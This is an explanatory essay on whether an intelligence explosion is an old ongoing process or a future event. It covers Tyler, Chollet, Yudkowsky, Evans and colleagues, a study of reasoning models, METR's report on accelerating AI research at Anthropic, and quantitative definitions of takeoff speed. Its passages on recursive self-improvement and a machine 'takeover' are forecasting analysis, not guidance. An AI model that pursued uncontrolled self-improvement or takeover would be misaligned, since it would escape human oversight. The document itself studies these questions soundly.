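Tyler takes his numbers from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago. That is about 37 doublings, or growth by a factor of roughly a hundred billion. Moravec put the doubling time of robot controllers at a year or two, about ten million times shorter.

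These figures do not fit the claim that a single exponential process has been under way all along, because an exponential has one doubling time. They describe either two processes or one that has sped up enormously. The arrival of computers would be a reasonable place to draw a natural boundary. That boundary is in the past, so it does not support the view that the explosion will start in the future. But it suggests that a very old trend can change pace abruptly, which is what people who hold that view expect to happen again.

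Brain size is also a poor stand-in for intelligence as Tyler defines it. A table in his 2009 video gives the brain as 6 per cent of an ant's body, 2.3 per cent of a human's and 0.01 per cent of a blue whale's. Because large animals tend to have relatively small brains, he predicted that future organisms would consist mostly of sensors and moving parts. He never offers a series of measurements of intelligence itself.

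In *Technology Explosion*, Tyler extends the idea to nearly the whole history of life. He counts photosynthesis, cellulose and DNA as "natural technologies", which combined with one another and made further innovations come faster. The intelligence explosion is then one part of a technology explosion, which he writes elsewhere is really another name for evolution. But if evolution as a whole is an explosion, "there is an explosion going on" was as true in the age of the trilobites as it is now, and the word does little to distinguish the present from earlier periods.

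Tyler called the future event a machine *takeover*. In another video from the summer of 2009, he said that the rise of the machines had been going on for centuries but that a takeover had not yet happened. He proposed to measure it by comparing the weight of the world's artificial sensors, processors, moving parts and stored information with that of their natural counterparts. He gave no figures but thought nature was clearly ahead on every count, and he asked viewers whether they would call it a takeover once machines made up 90 or 99 per cent. So he, too, expected machines to pass a threshold one day, but he refused to call that the explosion.

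### Did the old trend already include the feedback?

In May 2013 Tyler answered Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with a blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He criticized the thought experiment in which researchers run on the computers they are improving and reach infinite speed after 36 months. It treats the engineers behind Moore's law as a constant. Tyler replied that only their DNA was constant. He thought that culture had improved them, and cited as evidence the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. He added that their computers, software and networks had improved far more, and quoted the computing scholar Bo Dahlbom: "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain".

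A commenter on LessWrong drew the apparent conclusion that, because engineers were already using each generation of computers to build the next, the historical curve includes the feedback and there is no reason to expect progress to rise above it. Tyler agreed that this was his point.

The premise is right, but the conclusion holds only if the machines' share of the work stays the same. In a variation on Yudkowsky's example, suppose that doubling the speed of computers makes a team of people and computers only 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two), because the human half of the work doesn't speed up. Suppose also that each doubling is 1.41 times as hard as the last. The two effects cancel, and the team goes on doubling computer speeds every 18 months, as in the old trend. If computers then do all the research, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast at a job that is 1.41 times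 as hard, so the next one takes 71 per cent as long. The doublings take 18 months, 12.7, 9, 6.4 and so on, which add up to about 61 months instead of Yudkowsky's 36.

On these made-up but not unreasonable numbers, Tyler's correction slows the runaway but doesn't stop it. It does remove the corner in the curve. If machines take over the human half gradually, as he expected, each doubling also gets shorter gradually, and people looking at the chart might disagree by years about where the bend begins.

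Tyler also objected to such calculations in *Against The Singularity*, where he pointed out that progress depends on experiments as well as thought, and that robots' ability to sense and alter the world was not doubling every two years. He added that physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity, which Yudkowsky accepts. The need for experiments matters more, because it could keep doubling times from shortening even far from any physical limit.

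### Objections from the forum

Tyler argued in comment threads for years that the explosion was already under way, and other users objected on several grounds. One thought that most people use "intelligence explosion" for something more specific than exponential growth, but agreed that the past was worth studying. Tyler answered "Sure" and added that explosions also have to "wind up going rapidly". This is a significant concession, because a quantity that doubles every 15 million years is growing exponentially but not rapidly, so the early history of brains counts as part of an explosion only because of what came later. Whether something is exploding then depends on its future growth, which nobody can determine from the trend so far.

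Another user challenged the evidence from IQ scores. The Flynn effect may have ended in some well-off populations, and a 2011 study of 30 years of scores at the top of the range showed noisy trends, with gains in mathematics and declines in verbal scores. The user asked why Tyler used the present tense if the explosion had already stopped in these groups. Tyler replied that the Flynn effect would not go on forever and that he had made no claim about elites. By "effective intelligence" he mostly meant the intelligence of a person plus a computer, such as someone who does very well on a test by using a camera and an internet connection to get answers from a sweatshop of test-solvers.

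This answer saves the thesis but gives up its only standardised measure. IQ tests, for all their faults, give scores that researchers can compare across decades. Tyler proposed no similar test for a person with a search engine, so it remains plausible that effective intelligence is rising, but the claim that it is rising exponentially is unsupported.

In the thread on Yudkowsky's paper, one commenter proposed measuring how much people hold research back by checking whether laboratories run all night, with researchers waiting idle for results. A lab that works from nine to five could go at least three times as fast if its researchers never had to eat or sleep. Others answered that many labs do run all night. One had spent about three months designing and building an experiment, and then almost a year collecting data round the clock.

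Tyler disliked the test because it credits people with everything their culture gave them. To isolate what human biology contributes, he suggested considering feral children, who grow up without that culture and whom businesses rarely need. He also pointed out that computers wait for people because engineers built them to do sequential steps extremely fast, so computers that sit idle part of the time may still do much of the work. Intel's progress would stop at once without its tools, but it would also stop without its engineers. When both inputs are indispensable, removing one doesn't show how much it contributes.

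In the most damaging exchange, a commenter asked Tyler to add culture to one of Yudkowsky's basic models and show that this changed the conclusion. The commenter said it should be as simple as adding a few terms and solving a differential equation. Tyler replied that the request sounded vague and expensive, and that machine intelligence would be a product of human culture. The commenter gave up, complaining that he had asked for specifics and got generalities. The 61-month calculation suggests that Tyler could have met the request with little work and produced a modest but real result. Without such a result, knowing that a process began with the first brains doesn't help anyone predict what it will do in the next ten years.

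The LessWrong user antigonus had already worked out what the process view needs to show, in a comment under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). Let f(x, y) be the time a designer of intelligence x takes to build something of intelligence y. It is easy to believe that f(x, y) falls as x rises while y stays fixed, since a smarter designer reaches any given target sooner. But an explosion needs f(x, x + 1) to fall as x rises, which means that each designer must surpass itself in less time than the one before took. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because the target now rises with x.

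Tyler's examples of compilers, chip-design software and refactoring tools all support the easy claim. With better tools, engineers can design any given chip faster. But under Moore's law, the doubling time stayed roughly constant for decades, so the harder condition was not met in the field he cites most.

In the same thread, Tyler, posting as timtyler, agreed with critics that a tiny minority was unlikely to break away from the rest of civilisation. He found the idea more plausible for a large coalition or most of the planet.

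### New social units of thought

By 2026, people well beyond internet forums were describing the intelligence explosion in the present tense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that top AI developers say their technology has reached the threshold at which machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. If they are right, Axios adds, these may be the opening stages of an intelligence explosion. This is still the event view, since it dates the start of the explosion to the crossing of a threshold, and Tyler would presumably have disliked it as much as the older forecasts.

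Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, came closer to the process view in their *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They consider the familiar picture of a single machine that lifts itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They think that intelligence is not one quantity and that human intelligence is already a property of groups, so it isn't clear what surpassing the "human scale" would mean.

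They count several earlier intelligence explosions and argue that each came from a new form of collective thinking rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people accumulate knowledge over generations, so nobody had to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of the thinking into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the wider economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

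AI continues the series because developers train language models on the accumulated record of human communication. Evans and colleagues call mixed teams of humans and AI "centaurs". One person may direct many AI agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of each may work together in changing groups. An agent with a hard task can copy itself, give each copy part of the job and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

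They conclude that "in a very real sense, the intelligence explosion is already here", and they see it in four places: the reasoning of AI models, the work of centaurs, the groups of agents that have begun to copy themselves and collaborate, and the constitutional questions that all this raises. The last fits poorly, since a question about how to govern AI is not a growth in intelligence. The article is also less consistent about whether the explosion has begun than this sentence suggests. Its title refers to the "next" intelligence explosion, and shortly before the conclusion they advise readers where to look for it.

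Unlike Tyler, who sees a single explosion with no boundaries inside it, Evans and colleagues describe a series of explosions, each of which starts when a new unit appears. They therefore accept that there are thresholds, but think we have already crossed the latest one. They argue that policies against a single superintelligence may target something that will never exist, and that governments should instead build institutions for mixed societies, with AI systems that check other AI systems.

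The first step of the historical argument is weak. It relies on the social brain hypothesis for primates, which holds that living in larger groups favoured larger brains. Larger brains are an upgrade to individual hardware, even if social life was the reason for them. In the later cases, people could not redesign their brains, so they could only become more intelligent through new forms of organisation. AI developers can improve the individual model as well as the group. The history is therefore good evidence that organisation can raise intelligence a great deal, but it gives little reason to expect organisation to matter more than better models this time.

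### The study of reasoning models

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the experiments behind their claim that an explosion is going on inside reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the chains of thought and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views.

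The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart on the same problems, controlling for the length of the text. They found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions, 21 points more likely to change perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile views. The gaps for QwQ-32B were larger. These behaviours were also more common on harder problems. Gemini divided the texts into separate "voices" and identified more varied personalities and expertise in those of the reasoning models.

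An AI judge might see conversations everywhere. Kim and colleagues tested theirs, Gemini, on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Gemini can therefore tell real speakers apart, but the debates can't show how often it finds several voices in a text by one author.

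The researchers then tried to cause the behaviour. They took a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into 32,768 features. One feature is active on words such as "Oh!" when somebody in a conversation expresses surprise or realises something. They tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

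That is a large effect from one small intervention, but it need not come from anything like a society. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its answers, backtrack and set itself subgoals more often, and these habits would help a solitary thinker too. Kim and colleagues estimated that they account for only part of the gain. Their other controls also support a social reading, though more weakly. Boosting a randomly chosen conversational feature helped about four points more than boosting a random feature of another kind.

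In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the arithmetic game, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Over 250 training steps its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent. It also began to question and disagree with itself more, though neither was rewarded. Reconciliation hardly increased. The researchers also first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of the reward-based training, accuracy was 38 per cent in the dialogue group and 28 per cent in the monologue group. With a different 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was much wider by step 150, at 40 per cent against 18.

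Evans and colleagues go further, writing that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The causal experiments used small models, mostly on an arithmetic puzzle. The evidence for large models on hard problems is a statistical analysis of which behaviours go with correct answers. Kim and colleagues themselves note that the models were small and the tasks simple, and they decline to say whether the chains of thought are a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

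A more basic limitation of the study for this dispute is that none of the models built a better model. A larger model did write the dialogues that gave the smaller ones their head start, but this was a stronger model teaching weaker ones, and the experiment stopped after one round. The results concern how a model reaches an answer, and they would hold even if AI never improved again.

### An explosion without a rate

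Evans and colleagues give no growth rate, doubling time or start date for the present explosion, and no measure that would show it speeding up or slowing down. They deny that intelligence is a single quantity, so they could hardly give one number for it, but they could have measured something narrower, such as how long an organisation takes to solve a certain kind of problem. The number of agents is the only thing in the article that clearly multiplies, and it does not measure how well they think.

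The omission matters because the article's earlier explosions, such as writing and bureaucracy, spread over thousands of years. If the arrival of AI agents is an explosion in the same sense, the definition fits whether it transforms the world by 2030 or by the year 4000. The definition also doesn't require a feedback loop. Language made writing possible, but the article does not claim that each new unit of thought produced the next in less time than it had taken to appear.

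Yudkowsky would put much of what Evans and colleagues describe under combustion, his term for growth that comes from adding workers rather than from better minds. They could reply that a well-organised group is a better mind, as the scribe's accounting system was. This disagreement about AI is substantive and testable, since it depends on whether many organised copies of a model can match what a more capable model does alone. The answer could easily differ from task to task.

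### "Intelligence expansion"

Some writers who hold a process view have dropped Good's word "explosion". Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, instead use "intelligence expansion", which they define to include both very quick explosions and gradual development. They date its beginning to about 2.5 million years ago, when humans started to make tools, and describe it as intelligence escaping the limits of biology. They suspect that people who witnessed the scientific revolution or frequented the library of Alexandria may have felt on the brink of something similar.

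Their account of the feedback is more specific than Tyler's. An intelligent agent builds models of its surroundings and uses them to act. Better models let people change their surroundings more effectively, and the changed surroundings then require better models. Farming began with basic knowledge of plants and animals, which allowed people to settle. Larger settlements had to store goods, forecast the weather and manage waste, and solving these problems produced more knowledge and larger settlements.

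Unlike Tyler, Veitas and Weinbaum also describe how the loop can go wrong. They think the world now changes faster than people can model it, so people act on unreliable models and make things less stable, as in financial markets. The feedback that raises intelligence can therefore also end in catastrophe.

The term "expansion" works better than Tyler's usage because people can agree that intelligence has been expanding since the first stone tools and keep "explosion" for a fast phase, whether or not they think that phase has begun. But the broad term predicts very little, since nearly any history in which people learn things would fit it. Veitas and Weinbaum don't claim otherwise, and write that nobody knows whether a Singularity will ever happen.

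## The view that self-improvement is old and does not explode

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network library Keras, agrees with Tyler that civilisation as a whole is already a self-improving system, but he denies that it is exploding. He argued this in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), whose title originally used the word "Impossibility". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017), and Crivello also replied, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

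Chollet argues that a single brain achieves very little on its own. A scientist who makes a breakthrough relies on computers, colleagues, notes and mathematical notation for much of the work. So most of humanity's ability to solve problems, including how to design AI, lies in shared tools, and people have been using those tools to make better ones for thousands of years. Chollet expects future AI systems to join this process and change it no more than earlier aids to thinking did.

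Most of that is consistent with Tyler's view, but he believed the process was exponential and expected it to become alarmingly fast. Chollet believes that it has produced only "measurably linear progress", meaning about the same amount in each decade, and that it will keep roughly that pace in the age of AI. Their disagreement is about the rate of progress and does not depend on the word "explosion".

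### Bottlenecks

Chollet thinks that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, an interview clip, he imagines a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes. Air resistance keeps it from reaching infinite speed, and without air another limit would, such as the speed of light. He lists three kinds of friction in science. Larger groups of researchers spend more time communicating, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, and experiments get more expensive because earlier scientists have already done the cheap ones.

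The first two depend heavily on human brains. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to start from scratch, because nobody can copy and paste knowledge into a brain. A copy of an AI system has everything the original learned. The cost of experiments is a better argument for Chollet, since it applies to any researcher. How much it matters depends on the field, and most experiments in AI research need computing power, not telescopes or patients.

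Chollet also wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might speed up fiftyfold. Chollet's claim is true only if progress would barely speed up, which is hard to believe.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what generations of players had worked out together, so a single system can sometimes outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. Go is an easy case, though, because it has exact rules and simulating a game takes very little computation. In the full Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, Chollet grants that ability could grow exponentially within one field "to some extent". If AI research is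 such a field, that concession is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a more recent example of a bottleneck. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, which a year earlier people had hoped or feared would make software output explode. These companies ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects the same in research, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He may be right, but we would also see a moderate speedup shortly before machines took over the remaining human work.

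### How Chollet measures progress

Chollet does not measure scientific progress by counting papers or patents, because those counts reflect how many people work in science rather than what they achieve. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) reported that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew roughly tenfold in 50 years. Yet he thought physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. Thorstad found that effort per result also rose in drugs and computer chips.

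In 2012 this was only Chollet's impression. He later cited a 2018 study by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries. If scientific output were growing exponentially, the total significance of discoveries per decade should rise, because they either came faster or mattered more. Chollet reports that the total is flat in physics, biology and medicine.

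The 2012 essay also contains a small model of why research gets harder. A new field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact from 0 to 100 and a random effort requirement from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next. He argues that exponentially growing resources only cancel out this decline, so progress is linear.

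His figures do not show an exponential fall, which would require the same ratio at each step. The second researcher achieved 39 per cent as much as the first, and the third 79 per cent as much as the second. A square-root law fits better. If researchers accept discoveries that take twice as much effort per point of impact, they find about twice as many. The average effort per point also doubles, so twice the total impact takes four times the effort. If the first researcher achieves 801, this law gives 332 for the second and 255 for the third. If total effort doubles every ten years, total impact doubles every twenty, so progress is still exponential until the field runs short of discoveries.

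Chollet then applies his exponential fall to an AI that does AI research and builds each finding into itself. Each finding speeds up the work but is worth less than the one before by a fixed factor. The AI's total knowledge and speed both approach a ceiling, so it ends up making smaller and smaller discoveries at a constant rate. This resembles Chalmers's series of gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Under the square-root law, an AI whose speed is proportional to its knowledge would instead make linear progress on fixed hardware, which is still not an explosion. Chollet admits that even his AI might improve exponentially at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. He had no data on how long that phase could last, and an explosion that lasted ten years would matter a great deal.

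His historical figures are also consistent with a burst of rapid progress. Suppose that each successive 50 years' worth of progress takes ten times as much effort as the last, which is roughly what he describes. If the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold and nothing else held them back, they would make the next 50 years' worth of progress in about ten weeks. The 50 years' worth after that would take about two years, and the next about twenty. Nobody could test this with human scientists, because nobody can train a thousand times as many physicists in a year, but people can copy software. Chollet would answer that something else always holds researchers back. His argument would then depend entirely on those bottlenecks, since diminishing returns of this size would not prevent the burst.

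### Intel

In 2010 the writer and former software engineer Ramez Naam gave Intel as an example of a long-running self-improvement loop, in a passage that Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes at length. Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design its processors. Faster chips let the teams run more detailed simulations, and the design software takes over more of the engineers' work, so Intel's products directly improve its ability to make the next ones. Naam calls such an organisation a superhuman intelligence because no individual could do what it does. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers.

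Vinding adds that even these companies are small parts of a world economy on which they depend entirely. If a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit their progress. He therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question of whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again.

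Revenue, however, is a poor measure of Intel's intelligence. A company that already sells to most of its market will grow more slowly even if its engineers get better. Its chips are a better measure, and the steady doubling of their transistor counts under Moore's law shows that a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

### Whether "linear" survives another measure

In his 2017 essay, Chollet went beyond science and claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world GDP refutes this. Crivello made a similar point with charts of world population and of output per person over the past 500 years. Though he was criticising Chollet, he concluded that "we're already living in" the singularity, which is the process view. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, also thought that science had been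 accelerating because its results help produce further results. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

Crivello also compresses the history of the universe into one year, in which farming begins 28 seconds before the year ends and the industrial revolution about half a second before it ends. This is weaker evidence than the charts, because any list of milestones chosen for their importance to people will cluster near the present, even if nothing is speeding up.

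| Quantity | How it has grown | Why one might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Exponentially | They count effort, not results |
| Significance of discoveries, rated by experts | Linearly | The ratings have no natural unit |
| Computer speed | A millionfold from 1960 to 2012, or a doubling every 2.6 years | Chollet counts computers as a resource that science uses |
| World output | Exponentially, with sharp increases in the growth rate | It rises with population |
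| Output per person | Slowly for most of history, then steeply | It includes much besides intelligence |

Only the expert ratings show linear progress, and they may hide exponential growth. As with chess ratings, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Suppose experts give the same score to any discovery that doubles the precision of measurement. If one such discovery were made each decade for ten decades, the graph of significance per decade would be flat, while precision would rise about a thousandfold.

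The dispute arises partly because "intelligence" can mean two things. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity, which they think has changed little in humans, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems using tools. Chollet's self-improving civilisation is a case of techne. The future event Yudkowsky has in mind would also raise individual cognitive capacity.

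Yudkowsky broadly agrees that physics, mathematics and medicine have made linear progress in recent decades, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a single AI to have the same problem. The two therefore disagree mainly about the cause. Better researchers could speed science up a great deal if it is slow because people organise it badly, but much less if it is slow because the remaining problems are harder.

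Exponential growth also need not be explosive, as Fermi's pile showed. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the slower example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, where the balance takes 70 years to double. So although Chollet's claim about linear growth is wrong for the economy and for computers, he could still be right that there is no explosion.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

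Naam used Intel as his earlier example, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and asks whether even a fully automatic loop would run away. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

If "strength" means Yudkowsky's k, the present value is between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement of 10 per cent would then lead to another 1 or 2 per cent, then to less, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 per cent. The loop would be real but would add little to the improvements people make themselves. Naam's use of "explosion" is close to the event view's definition, since he also reserves the word for a self-sustaining loop, and his position has little in common with Chollet's claim about linear progress. Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology",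 but no sudden leap to superintelligence soon. Tyler could accept that forecast and call it an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert similarly expects at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's case in four arguments. Data from OpenAI show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money. Progress in AI shows no sign of accelerating.

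In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam gave more figures to support the first argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. Extrapolating from METR's tests, Naam gets 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026, at an 80 per cent success rate. That is 133 times the figure from real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messy. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

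The gap is a good reason not to treat test scores as measures of research ability. But the 12-minute figure describes only a level of ability, and whether a loop can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The slow growth since June is more direct evidence on that question, though it covers only four months. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

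His fourth argument has held up worst. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November METR report on Anthropic's internal progress, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith counts among the sceptics, also find that AI progress has accelerated, though each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last.

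The faster pace does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. A loop with a k of 0.5 doubles the effect of whatever people put in but still fades when they stop. On this rough reading, METR's estimate implies a stronger loop than Naam's but not a self-sustaining one, unless k keeps rising as the models improve. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this finding because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, as *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out. Naam calls the redaction irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released.

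## Definitions by the speed of progress

Whether Anthropic's doubled pace counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how fast progress has to be. Several definitions specify a number or a rough pace. They don't require Good's ultraintelligent machine, so anyone with a decent measure of AI progress could apply them without judging whether a machine surpasses every human at everything.

### Years of progress in months

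The most prominent of these definitions is in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026), which describes an intelligence explosion as "compressing years of AI progress into months or less" and treats it as a possible result of automating AI research. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

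Hinton and colleagues argue that only thousands of people work on frontier AI, but once an AI system can do their job, a company can copy it to add the equivalent of millions more, and each better system enlarges that workforce again. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, assuming that AI does all the research and that research keeps producing results as it has so far. They consider an explosion far from certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists the obstacles they mention: limits on computing, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

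Their wording sets a much lower threshold than the five-week figure. Two years of progress in eleven months would meet it, which is only 2.2 times the old pace. METR's range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times, so on the most literal reading the company may already be having an intelligence explosion. Hinton and colleagues modelled a tenfold speedup, so they can hardly have meant that, but they did not specify a number.

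Other writers give numbers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI can do all the work of improving AI software, there is about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of progress in one year. It puts the chance of at least ten years of progress at about 20 per cent within one year and 10 per cent within four months. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, used a threshold of progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. These thresholds range from three to thirty times the old pace. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill declined to choose a threshold, and Davidson and colleagues called the exact speed "fairly arbitrary".

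The definitions also differ in what is speeding up. Hinton and colleagues refer to progress in AI, while Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development happening in years or months. The first could happen long before the second was visible in medicine or energy, where experiments take time.

### Returns to research effort

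Other definitions depend on whether progress keeps getting faster by itself. To assess this, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses r, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research effort to date on AI software doubles. Performance here means how much AI work the same chips can do. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort quadruples performance.

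Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The time for each doubling then follows in four steps:

1. One doubling of performance takes 1/r doublings of total research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. This factor is the same every time, so each doubling of performance needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through twice as much research a month.
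4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 2,900 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 128 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about a month |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 5 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1 day |

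At r = 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 it is faster than exponential. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so performance rises by the same amount every month. This is the linear progress Chollet describes, and his simulated researchers also came close to it. Chollet and the people who expect an explosion could agree on the formula and disagree only about whether r is closer to 0.5 or 1.5.

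The available estimates lean towards values above 1 but don't rule out values below it. Davidson and colleagues cite a range of 0.8 to 3.5 from the research group Epoch AI for gains in computing efficiency in several areas of AI. They also cite an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that includes other kinds of AI progress, with a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the table, that range corresponds to anything from one day to 2,900 years, so the evidence does little to narrow the possibilities. The central estimates in the September paper span a narrower range, from about 1.2 to 1.9, and are based on historical data from three areas of AI research.

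Those values allow a rough check of the tenfold speedup. Progress is ten times as fast once software efficiency doubles in a tenth of the time the first doubling took. If r is 1.9, that happens after 7 doublings, when software is about 130 times as efficient. If r is 1.2, it takes 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. For all the doublings to fit into a year and a half, the first would have to take between five and six months at r = 1.9, or about two months at r = 1.2. The tenfold figure is therefore plausible at the upper end of the range, but at the lower end it depends on a very fast start and a great deal of room for better software.

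The simple version of the formula also treats extra thinking as all that matters, although AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. If performance means efficiency, each doubling gives twice as many AI researchers, who need not be any smarter. Yudkowsky refused to count that kind of growth as an intelligence explosion when it came from Hanson's copied brains. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says the model describes a "labour explosion" instead. He adds that it may serve as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

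### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and use robots to build more chips and chip factories. They expect AI to automate these in that order, and name three types of explosion by how many of the loops are needed for very fast progress.

| Type | What AI improves | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Extra room before physical limits |
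|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | A factor of 10¹³ |
| AI-technology | Chip designs as well | Many months to produce enough of the new chips | About 75% | A further 10⁶ |
| Full-stack | The number of chips as well | Years to build new factories | About 90% | A further 10⁵, or 10¹⁴ using all the sun's energy |

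These are the chances if regulation, war and other human obstacles don't get in the way. The last column measures effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the software uses it. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so the software loop alone has room for about four more jumps of that size. That would also be enough for the 20 doublings that a tenfold speedup needs if r is 1.2.

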